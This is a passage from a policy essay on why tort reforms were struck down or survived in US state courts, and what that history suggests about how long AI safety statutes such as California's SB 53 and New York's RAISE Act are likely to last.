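The paper doesn't separate repeals from court rulings, but it generally describes all 40 as constitutional failures, so courts probably struck down most of them. Caps on noneconomic damages may have been the most vulnerable to challenge because a cap takes away money that a jury has already awarded. A limit on joint and several liability is harder to attack as an intrusion on the jury because it changes which defendant has to pay.

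Elliott found that 18 of 23 states kept their caps, a better result for the reformers than Grace and Leverty's. This is partly because Elliott counted states, while Grace and Leverty counted laws, so a state that lost one cap and passed another could appear twice in their count.

The failures came from 24 states, a few of which had several. Ohio lost five of its nine reforms, Illinois four of six and Florida four of eight, while Texas kept all six. The typical failed reform lasted about five years, and none lasted more than 12.

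The raw shares understate the long-run risk, because a law passed in 2004 had only a year in which to fail before the data ended. Grace and Leverty therefore used a hazard model, as Deng and Zanjani did for the adoption of reforms, to estimate each surviving reform's chance of falling in a given year. The formula is:

h(t, X) = h₀(t) × exp(Xβ)

Here h is the risk t years after enactment, and h₀ is the baseline risk at that age. X is the set of features of the reform and its state, such as how the state chooses judges, and β is the effect of each feature. If β for elected judges were 0.7, a reform in a state that elects judges would have about twice the risk at every age, because exp(0.7) is about 2.

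One version of the model let the baseline risk take any shape, and another made it rise or fall smoothly as a law aged. The two versions gave similar results, so Grace and Leverty used the second to calculate the yearly risks in the table. If those risks held steady, about 59 percent of noneconomic damages caps would last ten years, at a yearly risk of 5.1 percent, compared with about 86 percent of limits on joint and several liability, at 1.5 percent.

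Reforms were more likely to fail in states that elect their judges than in states with a merit plan, where judges face only an unopposed retention vote. Grace and Leverty suggest that voters may dislike tort reform, or that campaign money and interest groups may influence the judges. Poorer states and states with more conservative citizens also lost more reforms, though these results depended on the version of the model. The result for conservative states is surprising because they pass more tort reforms. Grace and Leverty guess that conservative legislatures are more likely to overreach and violate their state constitutions.

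The number of lawyers per person made no clear difference, but that figure counts every lawyer in the state, not just those who sue for injured people. The model also has many predictors for only forty failures. The difference between types of reform is the most reliable finding because it also appears in the simple counts.

### How state constitutions undid tort reform

Illinois capped noneconomic damages at $500,000 in 1995. The Illinois Supreme Court struck down the cap in *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), ruling on two injured people's cases from Madison County. According to the American Tort Reform Association's *Noneconomic Damages Reform*, the court found that the cap broke the state constitution's ban on special legislation (laws that favour one group without good reason) and violated the separation of powers.

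The court's second ground was that the legislature had taken over an ordinary power of trial judges. A judge who thinks a jury has awarded too much can reduce the award, as Judge Scott did in the McDonald's coffee case. The Illinois cap made that reduction automatically, whatever the evidence in the case.

Illinois legislators tried again in 2005 with a cap that covered only malpractice, at $500,000 for doctors and $1 million for hospitals. A trial court relied on *Best* to strike it down, and the Illinois Supreme Court agreed in *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010). The court had now thrown out caps on compensation three times in 35 years. Lloyd Karmeier, whom business groups had helped elect in the record-breaking 2004 race, dissented in part, but only one colleague joined him.

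Ohio's legislature passed a broad package of tort reforms in 1996, and the state's Supreme Court struck down all of it in *State ex rel. Ohio Academy of Trial Lawyers v. Sheward* (1999). The court held that legislators had re-enacted measures it had already found unconstitutional, and that the package broke a rule limiting each bill to one subject. Combining reforms in one bill had helped pass them in many states, but in Ohio it gave opponents a way to get them all struck down at once.

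Ohio's reformers changed the law and, with the voters' help, the court. A new statute that took effect in 2005 capped noneconomic damages for most injuries but exempted the most severe, such as the loss of a limb. By the time a plaintiff challenged it, three of the four justices in the *Sheward* majority had left. The court upheld the caps on noneconomic and punitive damages in *Arbino v. Johnson & Johnson* (2007). The exemption gave the justices a legal reason to treat the new cap differently from the old one, so it is hard to say how much the change of judges mattered.

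Because the Texas Supreme Court had rejected a malpractice cap in 1988, the legislature passed a new one in 2003 and asked voters to amend the state constitution to allow such limits. Voters narrowly agreed. Using their model, Grace and Leverty had already estimated a 99.9 percent chance that the Texas cap would survive each of the next two years, and they raised it to 100 percent because of the amendment. The amendment protects the cap from state judges, but a later legislature could still raise or repeal it.

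These cases give some support to the weak-parallel view, since courts struck down many of the reformers' victories. But reformers could rewrite a law, wait for new judges or amend the state constitution, and in Ohio and Texas they eventually got what they wanted.

The same constitutional provisions could protect people who sue AI companies. If Illinois had enacted SB 3444, the proposed liability shield for developers of advanced models, injured families could have cited *Best* to argue that the law was special legislation. This is an inference, since no court has ruled on such a shield. The argument wouldn't work against a federal shield, which would override state constitutions. It also wouldn't prevent the repeal of California's SB 53, because a legislature can normally repeal a reporting duty it has imposed.

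### California's malpractice cap

California's 1975 cap lasted 47 years without a change to its dollar amount. It nearly failed early on. In 1983 the state's Supreme Court voted 4 to 3 to strike down a companion provision that let doctors pay awards in instalments. The court then reheard the case and upheld the provision, also by 4 to 3. It upheld the cap itself in 1985.

Legislators had fixed the cap at $250,000 with no adjustment for inflation. By 2014, it took about $1.1 million to buy what $250,000 bought in 1975, so the cap had lost more than three-quarters of its value. Trial lawyers were the main funders of the 2014 ballot measure to restore that value, and insurers, hospitals and doctors paid for the campaign that defeated it. The cap's defenders were still organised and spending money almost 40 years after the crisis, which fits the campaign view.

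Trial lawyers and a consumer group then prepared another measure for the November 2022 ballot that would have removed the cap. Neither side wanted to risk losing the vote, and both were tired of the fight. In April 2022 they reached a compromise, which Newsom signed into law that May. It raises the cap in steps over ten years, to $750,000 for injuries and $1 million for deaths, and by 2 percent a year after that. The lawyers also got looser limits on their fees and withdrew their measure. After ten years, the cap for injuries will still be lower than the $1.1 million that would have restored its value in 2014.

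AI statutes also contain fixed dollar amounts. Inflation will reduce the real value of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation every year, and the penalty will shrink even faster relative to the revenue of a fast-growing developer. But inflation will also gradually bring more companies under the law by pushing their revenue past its $500 million threshold. A legislature could preserve a penalty's force by tying it to inflation or to the company's revenue.

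### What tort reform achieved

Elliott reviewed nine studies of state tort reforms. Their most consistent finding was that damages caps reduced the number of lawsuits, the size of awards and insurers' costs. A RAND study estimated that California's 1975 law cut what malpractice defendants owed by 30 percent.

The evidence on other reforms is thinner. One study that Elliott covers found that plaintiffs rushed to file before limits on joint and several liability took effect, but that the limits made no difference to the number of suits afterward. Other studies found that states with malpractice reforms spent less on hospital care for elderly heart patients, whose health did not get significantly worse. This suggests that doctors had been ordering some tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Elliott warns that, apart from the fall in insurers' losses, few of the findings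 had independent confirmation.

Reformers had also promised lower premiums. Joanne Doroshow of the Center for Justice and Democracy says tort reform "has failed and will fail again to reduce rates," and most earlier studies found little effect on premiums. Grace and Leverty think those studies were wrong to treat every law in force as equally likely to last. If a court strikes down a cap, the cap stops applying even to cases already under way. An insurer pricing Ohio policies in 1997 therefore had to allow for the chance that the cap would be gone by the time an injury that year came to trial. The court struck down the cap two years later.

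Grace and Leverty first used the usual method, which codes each reform as 1 if it is in force and 0 if it isn't. Only limits on joint and several liability, the most secure type of reform, were associated with lower premiums. When they replaced the 1 with each reform's estimated chance of survival, noneconomic damages caps and collateral source reforms were associated with lower premiums too. In the published version of the paper (Grace and Leverty 2013), they separated reforms that courts later struck down from those that lasted. The lasting reforms lowered malpractice insurers' losses and premiums, while the temporary ones had no statistically significant effect.

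This is a good explanation of why earlier studies disagreed, but it doesn't prove that expectations were the cause. Courts that uphold caps may also favour defendants in other ways that reduce insurers' costs. Grace and Leverty allowed for fixed differences between states and got broadly similar results, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. Doroshow's complaint is also partly right. Under noneconomic damages caps, insurers' losses fell by more than their premiums, so they kept some of the savings.

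*How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* used a national survey of household spending and found that families spent 6 percent less on car insurance after their state relaxed the collateral source rule. Caps on noneconomic damages and changes to joint and several liability had no measurable effect on this spending.

In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) compared state death rates from accidents other than car crashes. They associated tort reforms with about 24,000 fewer deaths between 1981 and 2000. States that capped noneconomic damages, restricted product liability or required stronger evidence for punitive damages had fewer of these deaths, while states that changed the collateral source rule had more.

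Economists usually expect less liability to cause more accidents, because companies have less reason to be careful. Rubin and Shepherd point out that many defendants, such as doctors and makers of medicines or safety equipment, reduce risk. If liability costs them less, they can charge less and supply more. People may also take more care when they expect less compensation for injuries. The study can't show which of these happened.

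The estimate has other weaknesses. Falls, poisonings and drownings made up about half of the deaths, and many of these have no obvious connection with anyone's liability. Other differences between states could also explain part of the result. Still, the estimate is evidence against the claim that cutting liability must have made people less safe, so it gives the correction view some support. For AI, the argument would be strongest for a tool that helps doctors find tumours, and much weaker for a companion chatbot whose makers face suits over suicides.

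### Why some laws last

*Reforms at Risk*, by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happens to reforms after they pass, in cases such as taxes, farm subsidies and airline deregulation. He argues that reforms last when they break up the network of interests around the old policy and give other people a reason to defend the new one.

Airline deregulation is the clearest example of a reform that lasted. In 1978 Congress passed a law to abolish the board that had protected airlines from competition. Airlines reorganised to compete, and those that couldn't either merged or closed, so few companies had reason to ask for the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but didn't change how Congress wrote tax bills, and lobbyists soon won new breaks. Patashnik and Zelizer use both examples in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* to argue that reformers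 need to weaken their opponents' institutions as well as win the vote.

Tort reform only partly fits this theory. It gave doctors and insurers protection worth defending, but trial lawyers stayed in business and kept challenging the laws in court.

In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik cited research finding that a new federal programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being changed or ended in each of its first ten years, and about a 1 percent chance of being ended. The risk declines after that. The average noneconomic damages cap was therefore about five times as likely to end in a given year as a young federal programme. The comparison is rough because legislatures usually end programmes, whereas courts usually ended caps.

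Patashnik also warned that a law is at risk if it imposes large, immediate losses on an organised group while spreading its benefits thinly across the public. He added that laws passed with one party's votes are more likely to face repeal than laws passed with the same number of votes from both parties. SB 53 fits the first description fairly well, because the companies that must comply know who they are, while nobody can name the people it might save from a disaster. Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* that policy analysts usually ask whether a law can pass and seldom whether it will build support afterwards.

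The economist Zach Freitas-Groff offers a different explanation for why laws last. He collected more than 800 state policies that had gone to a referendum since 1900, with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. He used a regression discontinuity design: policies that barely passed should be much like those that barely failed, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the vote itself. A hundred years later, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed.

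Freitas-Groff found little sign that policies created their own supporters. Instead, people stopped paying attention after the vote, so whichever side had won tended to keep its victory. He found similar patterns in smaller samples of ordinary legislation. If he is right, an AI law can last without devoted supporters, provided its opponents lose interest.

That seems unlikely to happen soon. In his data, policies that were likely to attract more interest after the vote lasted less well, and AI is still becoming a bigger political issue. His measure of survival is also generous, because it counts a policy as surviving if some version of it is still in force. It might count Colorado's original act as surviving, even though the replacement dropped the duty to look for discrimination. It would also count California's malpractice cap as surviving in 2021, even though decades of inflation had reduced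 its real value.

### Features that make AI laws more or less durable

**Late start dates.** The postponements in Colorado and the EU are fairly direct evidence that late start dates weaken a law, while SB 53, with a wait of only three months, started on time. Social Security faced the same danger. Congress passed it in 1935 but planned to pay no monthly pensions until 1942, and by the end of the 1930s its supporters had brought the date forward to 1940 to give people a reason to defend the programme. Medicare was running within a year of being passed. However, legislators may allow a long wait because a law already has powerful opponents, so the delay isn't always what weakens it. New York's RAISE Act will be another test, as it is due to start on 1 January 2027, about a year after Hochul signed it.

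**Duties left to rulemaking.** When a statute tells officials to work out the details, its opponents get a second chance to weaken it. The best evidence comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another financial crisis. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61 percent of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed. In the first three months of 2011 alone, 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on the act, according to Patashnik and Zelizer. The Chamber of Commerce is using the same opportunity in Colorado. These cases suggest that California's new standards for AI auditors will attract similar pressure. But writing every duty into the statute would also be risky in a fast-changing field, because officials can update rules without a new act.

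A law that one official enforces can stop working without a vote. In Colorado, an agreement between the attorney general and two opponents suspended enforcement. Legislators can also weaken a law by limiting the money for enforcement. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how Republicans in Congress refused to give financial regulators much larger budgets for their work under Dodd-Frank, which weakened the act in a way voters hardly noticed. We can only infer whether SB 53 will be weakened in these ways. A determined attorney general could make it stronger than its text suggests, but the next one could choose not to enforce it.

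**Private rights of action** protect a law from neglect by officials. They also create a group of lawyers with a reason to defend it, and the long fight over California's malpractice cap shows how persistent such lawyers can be. But the history of tort reform shows that private suits also create opponents. Businesses that would tolerate a rarely enforced statute may fight hard against one that gets them sued every month. SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, allows private suits, so it will probably be harder to ignore than SB 53 and more tempting to repeal. This is an inference, and it could be wrong if few people sue. State constitutions may offer less protection here than in *Best*, since a legislature has more freedom to take back a right to sue that it created itself.

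**Clauses that yield to federal law.** No general federal AI law exists to trigger these clauses, so any judgement about them is inference. A clause saying that a state law gives way where federal law overrides it changes almost nothing, because the US Constitution already requires that. The Illinois shield bill, by contrast, would have lapsed once Congress passed overlapping rules. If a safety statute had a clause like that, a weak federal law could end it, and the state would have to pass it again if Congress later repealed the federal rules. SB 53 handles incident reports more safely by letting the state accept reports under a federal rule that is roughly equivalent or stricter. This addresses the complaint about duplicate paperwork while keeping the state's own reporting requirement.

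Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it, especially if repeal would save their competitors money. But banks spent heavily on lawyers and compliance under Dodd-Frank and still kept lobbying to weaken it. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that spending protects a reform only when companies change in ways that are expensive to reverse, as the airlines did.

By that standard, SB 53 probably gives developers little reason to defend it. A company would lose almost nothing if it stopped publishing a safety framework, and the largest ones would have written something similar anyway. Illinois's annual audits could build more support because they will create firms that depend on the requirement for income. Those firms could then defend it as trial lawyers defend tort law. This is also an inference. The drawback is that the firms would have good reason to defend the requirement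 even if their audits found nothing useful.
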